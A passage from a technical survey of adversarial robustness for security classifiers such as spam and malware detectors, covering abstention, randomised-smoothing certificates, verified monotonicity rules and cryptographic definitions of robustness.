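The provider would also have to wait for the whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system that can't wait could run the check later, for example once a day, and remove what it finds. Their experiment with handwritten letters shows why the learner needs the batch. The attacker found letters that the classifier mislabelled and repeated them many times. A method that chooses what to reject before seeing the test inputs can't stop this, because the attacker only has to find one error that the method accepts and repeat it. A version of Rejectron that compares unlabelled training and test inputs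 rejected mostly the repeated letters.

The guarantee is much weaker if no rule in the family is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below roughly 10%, the square root of 1%, ignoring constant factors. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) states the trade-off more generally. If λ measures how badly the best rule fits the two kinds of data, a learner that rejects at most a fraction ρ of ordinary inputs can't guarantee an error below the order of λ/ρ, however much data or computing time it has. Halving ρ doubles the lowest error it can guarantee. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a newer algorithm with a guarantee of this form.

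*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that learn a series of actions by imitation and can stop when the situation becomes unfamiliar.

### Detecting an attack is about as hard as classifying it

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that abstention doesn't improve robustness much when the detector judges each input separately and the attacker can move an input only a limited distance. This is true even though recognising that someone has altered an input seems easier than working out its correct label.

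A detector is robust on x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects. From such a detector we can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier uses the detector's label for an input x′ if the detector accepts x′. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts and uses that input's label.

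Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The same argument explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

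The converse also holds for ordinary distances between images. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, we can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject some unaltered inputs, so its ordinary accuracy can be lower than the classifier's.

Both constructions require a search that is usually too slow to run, so an efficient detector may still exist where no efficient classifier does. But they need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data probably limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. He uses the result to check published claims about detectors. Suppose a detector for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, is reported to have 90% accuracy against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel on a scale of 255. This would imply a slow classifier with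 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4 steps, but the best known figure at the time was about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, the claims for 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. Later tests broke many of these defences completely.

Rejectron is consistent with this because its guarantee is different. It processes the whole batch before rejecting anything, and it may still accept and misclassify up to a fraction ε of the batch. If the provider kept using the same rejection rule the next day, a spammer could look for a message that the rule accepts and the classifier mislabels, then send it a million times.

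### Choosing the message and writing down the set

Adversarial risk, like the PAC guarantee, is an average over natural inputs. Even if a spam filter had an adversarial risk of 1%, which would be remarkably low, a spammer could still search for one of the vulnerable messages and send many copies of it.

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) removes the average by letting the attacker choose the original input and its label as well as the alteration. The learner classifies inputs one at a time, and the theory bounds its total number of mistakes when some rule in the family is always right. Such a bound would protect against a spammer who keeps repeating a successful message, but far fewer families have one.

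Even with threshold rules, whose VC dimension is 1, an attacker can force the learner to make an unlimited number of mistakes. If the score can be any number between 0 and 1, the attacker can pick one above the scores of all known legitimate messages and below those of all known spam, then make the opposite of the learner's answer the correct one. Some threshold still fits all the labels so far, so the attacker can repeat this forever.

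A security engineer also has to supply the perturbation set, because robust training requires A(x) for every training example. For software, that means deciding which altered programs still work. Ashkezari also studies learners that have only some prior information about the set. Montasser discusses another approach, which gives the learner a "perfect attack oracle" that finds a successful alteration whenever one exists, so nobody has to write the set down. Existing attack programs aren't perfect in this sense, since they often miss alterations that a better attack finds.

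If the set of attacks is too small, the theorems don't limit the damage from attacks outside it, which can be severe. In the REPLICANT experiment, Android detectors lost nearly all their protection once the attacker could use pieces of code that were missing from the training data.

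## Certificates and verified rules for security classifiers

Adversarial risk is an average over unseen inputs. A defender can also try to prove properties of a particular trained classifier. A certificate covers only the inputs near a given one, while a verified rule covers all inputs. One such rule is that posting more links never makes a Twitter account look less like a spammer's to the classifier.

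### Randomised smoothing

Large neural networks are too complicated to check exactly. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. To classify an image, the defender makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label then stays the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

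R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In outline, the proof runs as follows.

1. An attacker moves x by δ, so the noisy copies now centre on x + δ. The label survives if the network still gives it to more than half of them.
2. The defender knows only p, and so has to assume the least favourable network with that p.
3. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It gives the winning label on the near side and another label beyond. To produce a share p at x, the boundary must lie at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
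4. The attacker's move brings the centre closer to the boundary by |δ|, so the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ). This is above 1/2 as long as |δ| is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with each of its 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and let σ = 0.5. The network labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "stop sign". The defender can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, R is about 0.64. An attacker could shift every number by 0.0115, or about three steps on a scale from 0 to 255, without changing the label. If all 10,000 copies had received the same label, R would have been about 1.6.

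No proof that uses only p and σ can give a radius larger than R, because the network with the flat boundary changes its label just beyond R.

The method grew out of differential privacy. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the definition to the pixels of an image instead of the records in a dataset. Suppose the noise ensures that changing a few pixels can raise or lower the probability of any label by a factor of at most e^ε. The most likely label then stays ahead if it started more than e^(2ε) times as likely as its nearest rival, since its probability can fall by a factor of e^ε while the rival's rises by the same factor. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the guarantee holds for any ε below about 1.1. Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't use differential privacy, and it gives a much larger radius for the same noise.

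The radii were still small in practice. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly with a certificate of at least that radius, was 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

### Certificates that count byte edits

Gaussian noise doesn't suit programs, because adding 0.3 to a byte doesn't give a valid byte. Euclidean distance doesn't suit them either, because inserting one byte shifts all the later ones, so two nearly identical files can differ at almost every position. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead measures distance by how many bytes the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces, and it uses deletions as noise. The defender makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte with a probability q, such as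 99.5%, classifies what remains of each copy, and takes a vote among the results.

The radius is easy to derive for replacements. Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes. With probability q^r, the random deletions remove all of them, and the remaining bytes are the same as they would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change the share of votes for "malware" by at most 1 − q^r. If that share was originally μ, malware keeps its majority as long as

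μ − (1 − q^r) > 1/2

With q = 99.5% and μ = 98%, this holds for up to 130 bytes. Huang and colleagues proved that the same radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. Their proof compares the original and altered files using the longest sequence of bytes that appears in the same order in both.

They tested the method on MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. The values in the last column of the table are calculated from the formula, assuming a unanimous vote.

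| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is already at or near its ceiling in every row, so a more confident network would hardly increase it. The defender has to delete more bytes to get a larger radius, and accuracy drops sharply when 99.9% are deleted. With 99.5% deleted, the certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%. A second dataset, collected from VirusTotal, was harder, and reaching a median radius of 68 bytes on it reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

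Attackers rarely want a scanner to flag a harmless file, so the defender can favour the "malware" label by requiring less than half the votes. This raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without changing overall accuracy. By the formula, to reach a radius that large, the scanner must flag a file when only about 5% of its shortened copies look malicious.

A radius of 128 bytes is larger than the changes some attacks make, such as the 50-byte changes in the study of Gmail's file router. Huang and colleagues also examined a set of YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts use to recognise malware, and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But the median radius at 99.5% deletion was only about 0.06% of the file's size, and a malware author who copies in a harmless library will exceed it many times over. Smoothing still helped against some larger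 attacks. In tests of six published attacks, four had their lowest success rate against smoothing, though no certificate covers most of those results.

Later work has improved on this more clearly for text than for malware. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of longer inputs, which can usually tolerate it. For text classifiers, this increased the median number of inputs that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

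In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smooth over 2,381 features of a Windows program instead of its bytes. They divide the features into groups of about 50, randomly set a fifth of the groups to zero, and add noise to some of the rest. Their certificate covers a limited change in the features, so a defender still has to work out how much an attacker can change them by rewriting the program. They also use only 50 noisy copies. Even if all 50 get the same label, the defender can be 95% confident only that the true share of noisy copies with that label is above about 93%, which limits the certified radius.

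### Rules based on what is expensive for an attacker

All these certificates start from a particular input. A defender can measure how many test inputs have one, but an attacker may choose an input unlike any in the test set. Chen, Liao and colleagues therefore train classifiers to satisfy rules for every possible list of features (*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, 2021). They base the rules on what attackers can change cheaply.

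Researchers collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts from an underground forum to find out what spammers can change cheaply. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for those advertised with longer names. Accounts with more followers also cost more, but anyone can rewrite a profile description for free.

Let F(x) be the classifier's score for input x, where a score of 0 or more means "malicious". Chen and colleagues define five rules, each of which must hold for every pair of inputs x and x′ that fits its description.

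| Rule | Requirement | Use for Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If only feature j increases, the score never falls (or, for some features, never rises) | More followers never make an account look more like spam |
| Stability | If only feature j changes, by any amount, the score changes by at most c | c = 8 for each cheap feature |
| High confidence | If the classifier gives x at least a probability δ of being malicious, changing cheap features can't make it look harmless | δ = 98%, for a change to any one cheap feature |
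| Redundancy | To reverse such a confident detection with cheap changes, the attacker must change something in each of several groups of features | Changes within one of four groups are never enough |
| Small neighbourhood | If no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, the score changes by at most c · ε | ε = 0.1 and c = 50, so at most 5 |

How much protection these rules give depends on their constants. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9. The stability rule lets one cheap change lower the score by up to c = 8, so on its own it protects only accounts that the classifier considers at least 99.97% likely to be spam. Reducing c to 2 would extend this protection to accounts above about 88%. In one comparison, this reduction lowered the share of spam accounts caught from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised false alarms from 2.1% to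 2.9%.

The classifier is a list of if-then clauses, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. Chen and colleagues train it in a loop.

1. A standard learning program adds a decision tree, which the method converts into clauses.
2. A verifier searches for two inputs that break a rule. It writes the search as an integer program, a set of linear constraints on whole-number variables. If the constraints have no solution, no such pair exists, and the rule holds for every input.
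3. If the verifier finds a pair, the method adds a constraint that rules it out and retrains the clauses subject to all the constraints so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the classifier passes. The program then adds another tree.

One example is a detector for cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. More background threads should make a website more suspicious, but the verifier found that a site with one thread could score higher than an otherwise identical site with three. The new constraint required the clause covering the one-thread site to contribute no more to the score than the clause covering the three-thread site. This also fixed every other pair of sites that triggered the same clauses.

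The loop can fail if no classifier of the chosen form satisfies all the constraints, but it succeeded for the rules tested on three datasets. The table compares the results with an ordinary classifier made of decision trees.

| Dataset | Rules | Malicious inputs caught, ordinary classifier | Malicious inputs caught, with rules | False alarms, ordinary classifier | False alarms, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
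| Cryptojacking websites | Four together | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Twitter spam accounts | Five together | 87.0% | 81.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Spam links on Twitter | One at a time | 99.0% | 92.9–97.6% | 1.5% | 2.8–5.4% |

Chen and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest. That seems fair for the spam account classifier, but the cryptojacking detector raises about ten times as many false alarms, which could overwhelm analysts when real cases are rare. Training also took a median of 29 hours for the spam account classifier and three days for the link classifier, compared with about a minute for an ordinary classifier.

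Verified rules give a stronger guarantee than training against attacks. Chen and colleagues trained neural networks on examples that violated each rule, then used a standard attack to search for more violations. They found violations in every network trained this way on the spam links. They didn't have to rely on an attack to check their own classifiers, because the verifier had proved that no violation existed.

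Dropping the features that attackers can easily change would have been even safer, but much less accurate. A classifier for spam links that didn't use them caught 79.9% of the spam, while one that used them under the high-confidence rule caught 97.6%.

### Resilience: robustness on nearby test sets

Rules for every possible input may be too strict, since many combinations of features never occur. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) proposes a requirement between these rules and certificates for individual test inputs. A classifier is called stable on x if it gives every input in the perturbation set A(x) the same label as x, and robust on x if that label is also correct. The classifier is resilient on x if it is robust on x and stable on every input in N(x), a neighbourhood of inputs that the tester might have drawn instead of x.

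In their illustration, a classifier is robust on 70% of one test set but only 40% of another whose points lie close to those of the first. Its resilience is 40% on both. To see whether robustness varies like this in practice, they replaced each test input with a random neighbour and repeated this 100 times. For one classifier of breast-cancer data, robustness varied from 90.4% to 95.6%, while accuracy varied only from 94.1% to 95.6%.

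The difference can affect which classifier a defender chooses. Calzavara and colleagues compared two breast-cancer decision trees of the same depth, one of them trained to resist attacks.

| Tree | Robustness | Resilience (proved lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained to resist attacks | 94.1% | 79.3% |

The second tree scores better on robustness but worse on resilience. The lower bounds are exact here, because for each tree the researchers could build a nearby test set on which robustness was that low. However, none of the study's three datasets concerns security, and the attacker's limits were artificial.

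In these experiments, N(x) is a box around x, and an attacker can change a feature by any amount up to a limit. If the classifier is stable throughout the box, we can cross the box in small steps without changing the label. Resilience is therefore the same as ordinary robustness against a stronger attacker, who first moves x anywhere in the box and then makes the usual changes. It adds a safety margin around each test input but doesn't cover an attacker who starts outside these boxes.

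Calzavara and colleagues consider Chen and colleagues' rules too conservative, and say that stability over all inputs essentially requires a classifier not to use the features an attacker can change. The results for spam links suggest that this claim is too strong, because the high-confidence classifier also passed the stability test and gained a lot of accuracy from features that are easy for an attacker to change.

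Checking resilience requires finding the regions where a classifier is unstable, which becomes slow when many trees vote together. Even checking robustness on a single input is NP-complete for such ensembles. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by restricting the trees. If an attacker can change a feature by at most k, any two trees that test this feature must use thresholds more than 2k apart. No allowed change to a feature can then affect two trees at once, so a verifier can analyse each tree separately and combine the results. Verification takes seconds, but the restriction reduces accuracy somewhat.

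### Whether a certificate makes a classifier secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate's radius describes the distance to a change of label, which is the distance to a successful attack only if the current label is right. A mail provider can't assume this about an incoming file, because an attacker may already have altered it. In that case, the radius may be the distance back to the correct label or to another wrong one. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated the problem with large changes to images that gave them wrong labels and "spoofed" certificates.

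Defenders can reply that a certificate is meant to stop attacks on inputs the classifier classifies correctly. A certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes does guarantee that an attacker who starts from the test files and edits at most 128 bytes can cause errors on at most about 9% of them.

The reply also works for some incoming files whose history nobody knows. Suppose a scanner labels a file harmless with a certified radius of 130 bytes, and no attacker can edit more than 128 bytes. The original file must be within that radius, so the scanner would have labelled it harmless too. The label is therefore wrong only if the scanner would also have been wrong about the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label doesn't change if the attacker stays within the certified distance.

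The dispute therefore depends on how much attackers can change an input and which inputs they start from. A malware author can add thousands of bytes, or start with a program that the scanner already misses, so Cullen and colleagues' objection succeeds against a 128-byte certificate for malware. The objection would be weaker if something other than the classifier limited the changes, such as a file format that lets the sender control only a few bytes.

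Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worry that published certificates can help attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications*, they used certificates to guide attacks on image classifiers, and these attacks found the smallest successful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks. They recommend keeping certificates confidential. This conflicts with the principle of open design, and it would do little against someone with a copy of the model, who can calculate the certificates too. Publishing a certificate doesn't make it false, however. Huang and colleagues' proof already assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power. Publication only helps the attacker search faster outside the certified radius.

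Some of these objections don't apply to Chen and colleagues' rules. The rules hold for altered and unaltered inputs alike, so a defender doesn't need to know which is which, and an attacker can't get around them by starting from an unusual account. Most of the rules also don't depend on a measure of distance. Publishing them is probably less harmful too. A spammer who learns that followers lower the spam score has a reason to buy some, but the defender chose that rule because followers are expensive.

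The rules don't solve the problem of wrong labels, though. Like certificates, they hold even for a classifier that calls every account legitimate. The high-confidence and redundancy rules protect a detection only if the classifier was at least 98% sure of it. The classifier that obeyed all five rules missed 18.4% of spam accounts without any attack, and a spammer who finds out what one of those accounts looks like can set up more like it. The protection also weakens if followers become cheaper to buy, because evading the classifier then costs less, even though the proof of monotonicity remains valid.

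## Definitions borrowed from cryptography

Huang and colleagues' certificates hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Most encryption has a weaker guarantee. When a short key protects a long message, an attacker with unlimited time can try every key, so cryptographers prove only that nobody can break the scheme with a realistic amount of computation. Garg and colleagues asked whether classifiers could benefit from the same weaker standard. Even if a harmful alteration exists for almost every input, a classifier may be safe in practice if finding one takes too much computation.

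### The game, move by move

Garg and colleagues define robustness as a game between a challenger and an attacker. Inputs are strings of n bits, and the attacker may flip at most b of those bits. The classifier h can reject an input as altered instead of labelling it.

1. The challenger draws labelled examples from the distribution D and trains h on them.
2. The challenger draws one more example, (x, y), and gives it to the attacker.
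3. The attacker may query h on any inputs and draw more examples from D, and then submits an input x′.
4. If x′ is the same as x, the attacker wins if h(x) ≠ y. If x′ is different, the attacker wins if it differs from x in at most b bits and h gives it a label other than y.

Rejecting an altered input defeats the attacker, but rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error. A classifier therefore can't win by rejecting everything.

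A learning algorithm is computationally robust with risk R if every efficient attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. An attacker is efficient if its computation grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without this limit, the attacker's best chance of winning is the version of adversarial risk that compares the classifier's answer with the original input's label.

The definition is falsifiable if D is easy to sample and the learning algorithm is efficient. The challenger then needs only modest computation, so anyone who claims to have broken a classifier can prove it by playing the game repeatedly and winning more often than R.

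In the encryption game, the attacker chooses the messages, whereas here the challenger draws x at random. This models an attacker who has one particular message to deliver, but not a spammer who can try different advertisements until the filter misses one.

### A signature on every input

Garg and colleagues then used digital signatures to build a task in which the limit on computation makes a difference. The owner of a secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the signing key would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

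One construction starts with any task and a classifier h that errs on a share α of ordinary inputs, but on a much larger share β if an attacker flips a few bits. In the new task, every input x comes with a signature of x. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise. An attacker who changes x therefore needs a valid signature for the changed version. An efficient attacker can't produce one, but an attacker with unlimited time can try every signature until one passes.

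The classifier also needs the public key, but a learner normally receives only examples. In the full construction, the data source therefore creates a new key pair for each example and attaches the public key to the input. An attacker could then replace that public key with a different one and sign the altered input with the matching private key. To prevent this, the source stores the public key in an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the classifier can recover the key even after some bits have changed.

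Suppose the encoded key tolerates 1,000 flipped bits, a signature is 300 bits long, and flipping 5 bits of x is enough to fool h. An attacker with unlimited computing power then needs at most 305 flips, while an efficient attacker gains essentially nothing from flipping up to 1,000 bits.

Some classifiers can't reject inputs. A self-driving car, for example, has to respond to a traffic sign even if the image looks suspicious. For these classifiers, Garg and colleagues built a second task in which the signature determines the label. Each input carries many copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes too many flips, or forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. Efficient attackers therefore almost never succeed, but attackers with unlimited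 computing power succeed half the time, so the classifier does no better than chance against them.

### Why signatures don't stop spam or malware

In the first task, an honest source signs every natural input, whatever its label. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the input since it was signed, but not that the input is harmless. In the second task, a valid signature also reveals the label, but only because the source already knows it and signs accordingly.

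A spammer is the source of the message, and can create a pair of keys and sign it. The construction rules this out only by limiting how many bits the attacker can flip, which forces the attacker to stay close to an input that someone else signed. Spammers and malware authors have no such limit. Software companies sign their programs, but those signatures identify the publisher, and someone still has to decide which publishers to trust.

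A camera that immediately signs each photograph it takes would be closer to the construction. The signature would reveal later changes to the pixels, but not stickers put on a stop sign before the camera took the picture. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can benefit from limits on the attacker's computation.

### A secret inside the classifier

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, put the secret in the classifier and left the data unchanged. Their system sorts images into N classes using M yes-or-no classifiers. Before training each classifier, the designer randomly assigns every class to "yes" or "no". One classifier might learn to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, for example. Each class then has its own pattern of M answers. The system returns the class whose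 pattern is closest to the answers for a new image, or abstains if a fraction r or more of the answers differ from that pattern. The random assignments act as a key. The attacker may know everything else about the system, but sees only its final label.

Shi and colleagues prove security by reduction, as cryptographers do. They show that any successful attack on the whole system would also provide a change that fools a single random classifier with high probability. Suppose every permitted change fails against a random classifier with probability at least δ. An attack on the system then succeeds with probability at most

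exp(−2M · (δ/2 − r)²)

for δ/2 above r. With M = 500, δ = 30% and r = 5%, this is about 1 in 22,000.

The value of δ is an assumption. Shi and colleagues tested it with two attacks on CIFAR-10, and a better attack might show that δ is lower. If it fell to 10%, the bound in this example would be useless. Encryption also depends on assumptions, but far more people have tried to refute those. The proof covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance, not those who use each answer to choose the next query.

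### A gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse to their main result. Suppose efficient attackers win the game with probability at most α, attackers with unlimited computing power win with probability at least β, and the gap between α and β isn't negligible. If D is easy to sample and the learning algorithm is efficient, then some problems in NP are hard on average. NP problems have solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find.

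The proof turns the game into a source of hard puzzles.

1. Play the first two moves to get a classifier h and an example (x, y).
2. Write down the puzzle "find an x′ within b bits of x such that h(x′) ≠ y". Checking a proposed solution is easy.
3. A solution exists with probability at least β, but an efficient solver finds one with probability at most α.
4. Combine many puzzles into one that requires solving a share halfway between α and β.

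If α is 10% and β is 50%, about 500 of 1,000 puzzles have solutions, but an efficient solver can expect to solve only about 100. A combined puzzle that requires solving 300 of the 1,000 is almost always solvable, yet efficient solvers often fail. Requiring solutions to many such combined puzzles makes an efficient solver's chance of success negligible.

Proving such a gap without assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. This is why the signature construction has to assume that forging signatures is hard.

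For some tasks, a defender gains nothing from the attacker's limited computing power. Theorems about concentration of measure showed that small harmful changes must exist for certain distributions, but not that anyone could find them. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that an efficient attacker can find them if the features are independent of one another and the size of a change is measured by the number of features altered.

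### When the defender can't find the robust classifier

The defender's computing power is limited too. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) list four possible reasons why robust classifiers are hard to find. There may be none, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not yet have thought of the right algorithm. They then build a task for which the obstacle is computation.

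The task is to distinguish random bit strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random to any efficient algorithm. With 50-bit seeds and 100-bit outputs, the generator can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. More than 98% of random strings differ from every generated string in more than 10 bits. A classifier that checks whether an input is within 5 bits of a generated string would therefore be almost perfect, even if an attacker could flip any 5 bits.

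With 50-bit seeds, a computer could compare an input with every generated string. With much longer seeds this would take too long, so a robust classifier would exist but nobody could run it. Bubeck and colleagues therefore used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret pair of prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can run an efficient and robust classifier. The training examples contain enough information to determine which classifier is right, but working it out from them would break a standard cryptographic assumption, so an efficient learner can do little better than guess.

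Such a learner cannot achieve even ordinary accuracy, so the task does not yet show a difficulty specific to attacks. Bubeck and colleagues fix this by adding a number to each input that reveals the label. Ordinary learning becomes trivial because the classifier can just read that number. But an attacker can erase it with a small change, so efficient robust learning is as hard as before.

Nobody has shown that spam or malware detection is hard in this way. It isn't clear in general which realistic tasks allow efficient robust learning. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), which studies the problem for Gaussian data, still poses the question "How do we build a computational theory of efficient adversarial robustness?"

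### Limits on both sides

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss limit the computation of both the attacker and the defender and study how the outcome depends on those limits. They measure computation by circuit size, the number of logic gates needed. The attacker may submit any input, so there is no perturbation set.

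The game is scored using an assumed error oracle h(x, y), which is 0 if y is a valid answer to x and 1 otherwise. Neither player can consult the oracle, and both learn about it only from examples of inputs with valid answers. Each input has exactly one valid answer in a classification task but can have many in a generative task, such as writing text. The defender answers each input and may also flag it as suspicious.

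| Notion | Order of moves | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable attack | The attacker sends an input without seeing any model, and a defender answers it | Every defender within the budget often answers wrongly, and flags the attacker's inputs about as often as natural ones |
| Adversarial defence | The defender publishes a model and a flagging rule but keeps some random bits secret, and the attacker then sends an input | The model is accurate on natural inputs. Against every attacker within the budget, either it is mostly right or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones |
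| Active defence | As for an adversarial defence, but the defender computes a new answer after seeing the input | The same, with the new answer replacing the model's answer to the attacker |

An attack has to both cause errors and avoid notice, because either condition is easy to meet alone. An attacker could cause errors by sending strange inputs that nobody can answer, but a defender would notice them. Forwarding natural inputs would avoid notice but cause few errors.

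Public-key encryption gives an example of a transferable attack. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit, and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a learner can read the unencrypted copy. The attacker sends inputs in which the two bits are independent, so they differ half the time. An efficient defender can't decrypt the second bit or tell that the two might differ, so it is wrong about half the time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves related limits on input filters for language models.

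One example is a defence for threshold rules. Inputs are numbers spread evenly over a range, and the correct label is 1 above some unknown threshold and 0 below it. The defender picks a threshold that fits the training examples and flags any input between the highest example labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. Few natural inputs fall in this gap, but every input that the model gets wrong does. If the defender had to label every input, an attacker could force endless mistakes by choosing inputs in the gap. Flagging those inputs prevents the mistakes, however much computing power the attacker has.

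### Every classification task has an attack or a defence

The lack of a transferable attack doesn't guarantee that a defence exists. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, but no single move beats all the others. Similarly, each attack might fail against some defender while no defender withstands every attack.

Gluch and colleagues proved that a large enough difference in budgets removes this possibility for classification. Let S be a budget, and take any classification task that a circuit of size about √S can learn. At least one of the following then exists, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

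- a transferable attack of size S that works against every defender of size √S
- an adversarial defence of size S that works against every attacker of size √S.

The proof treats the contest as a game with one row for each attacker of size about √S and one column for each defender of that size. Each entry is the probability that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly plus the defender's success at telling attacks from natural inputs. The attacker tries to keep this sum low. Each player may choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the game has a definite value.

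Choosing randomly among all circuits of size √S would require an enormous circuit, but a player can do nearly as well by choosing among only about √S of them. Their combined size is about √S · √S = S, which explains the quadratic difference.

If the value of the game is low, the attacker's random mixture is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model and keeps the defender's mixture for the flagging rule. The rule tosses a secret coin. On heads, it flags an input if the mixture would, and on tails, if the mixture's label differs from the model's. An attacker who makes the model wrong where the mixture is right causes more disagreements than natural inputs do, which changes the flagging rate.

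*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) had proved that every learning task has an attack, a defence or a watermark. A watermark lets the person who trained a model prove that it is theirs. Under the new theorem, every task has an attack or a defence when budgets differ quadratically.

Gluch and colleagues call the result good news either way, since the defender has a defence or knows that looking for one within the budget is pointless. However, the proof doesn't provide a practical way to find out which case applies or to build the winning mixture, and the winner may change with the length of the inputs. A defender who can perform 10¹⁸ operations also gets a guarantee only against attackers who perform about 10⁹, which a laptop can do in about a second.

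### What the numbers guarantee

Gluch and colleagues compare the strength of their guarantees with what the earlier theorem implies. The table shows one of their two comparisons, in which the model's error and the chance of a failed training run are both 1%.

| Result | Attack: errors caused, at least | Attack: difference in flagging rate, less than | Defence: errors allowed, less than | Defence: difference in flagging rate, at least |
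|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier theorem | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.000005 |
| New theorem | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

Under the new theorem, if a task has a transferable attack, every small defender mislabels at least 10% of the attacker's inputs, about ten times the error rate on natural ones. Each defender also flags the attacker's inputs at a rate within one percentage point of its rate for natural inputs. In the earlier theorem, the two flagging rates could differ by up to 80 points, so a defender might easily notice the attack.

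If the task has a defence instead, then for every small attacker, either the model mislabels fewer than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the flagging rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. The second guarantee is very weak. A rule that flags 1% of natural inputs might flag 1.005% of the attacker's, and the defender would need about 16 million of the attacker's inputs to detect the difference reliably. Even then, the defender wouldn't know which inputs to block, so a mail provider could have an adversarial defence and still deliver most of an attacker's spam. The definition also sets no limit on how many natural inputs the rule may flag.

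### Why the theorem fails for generative tasks

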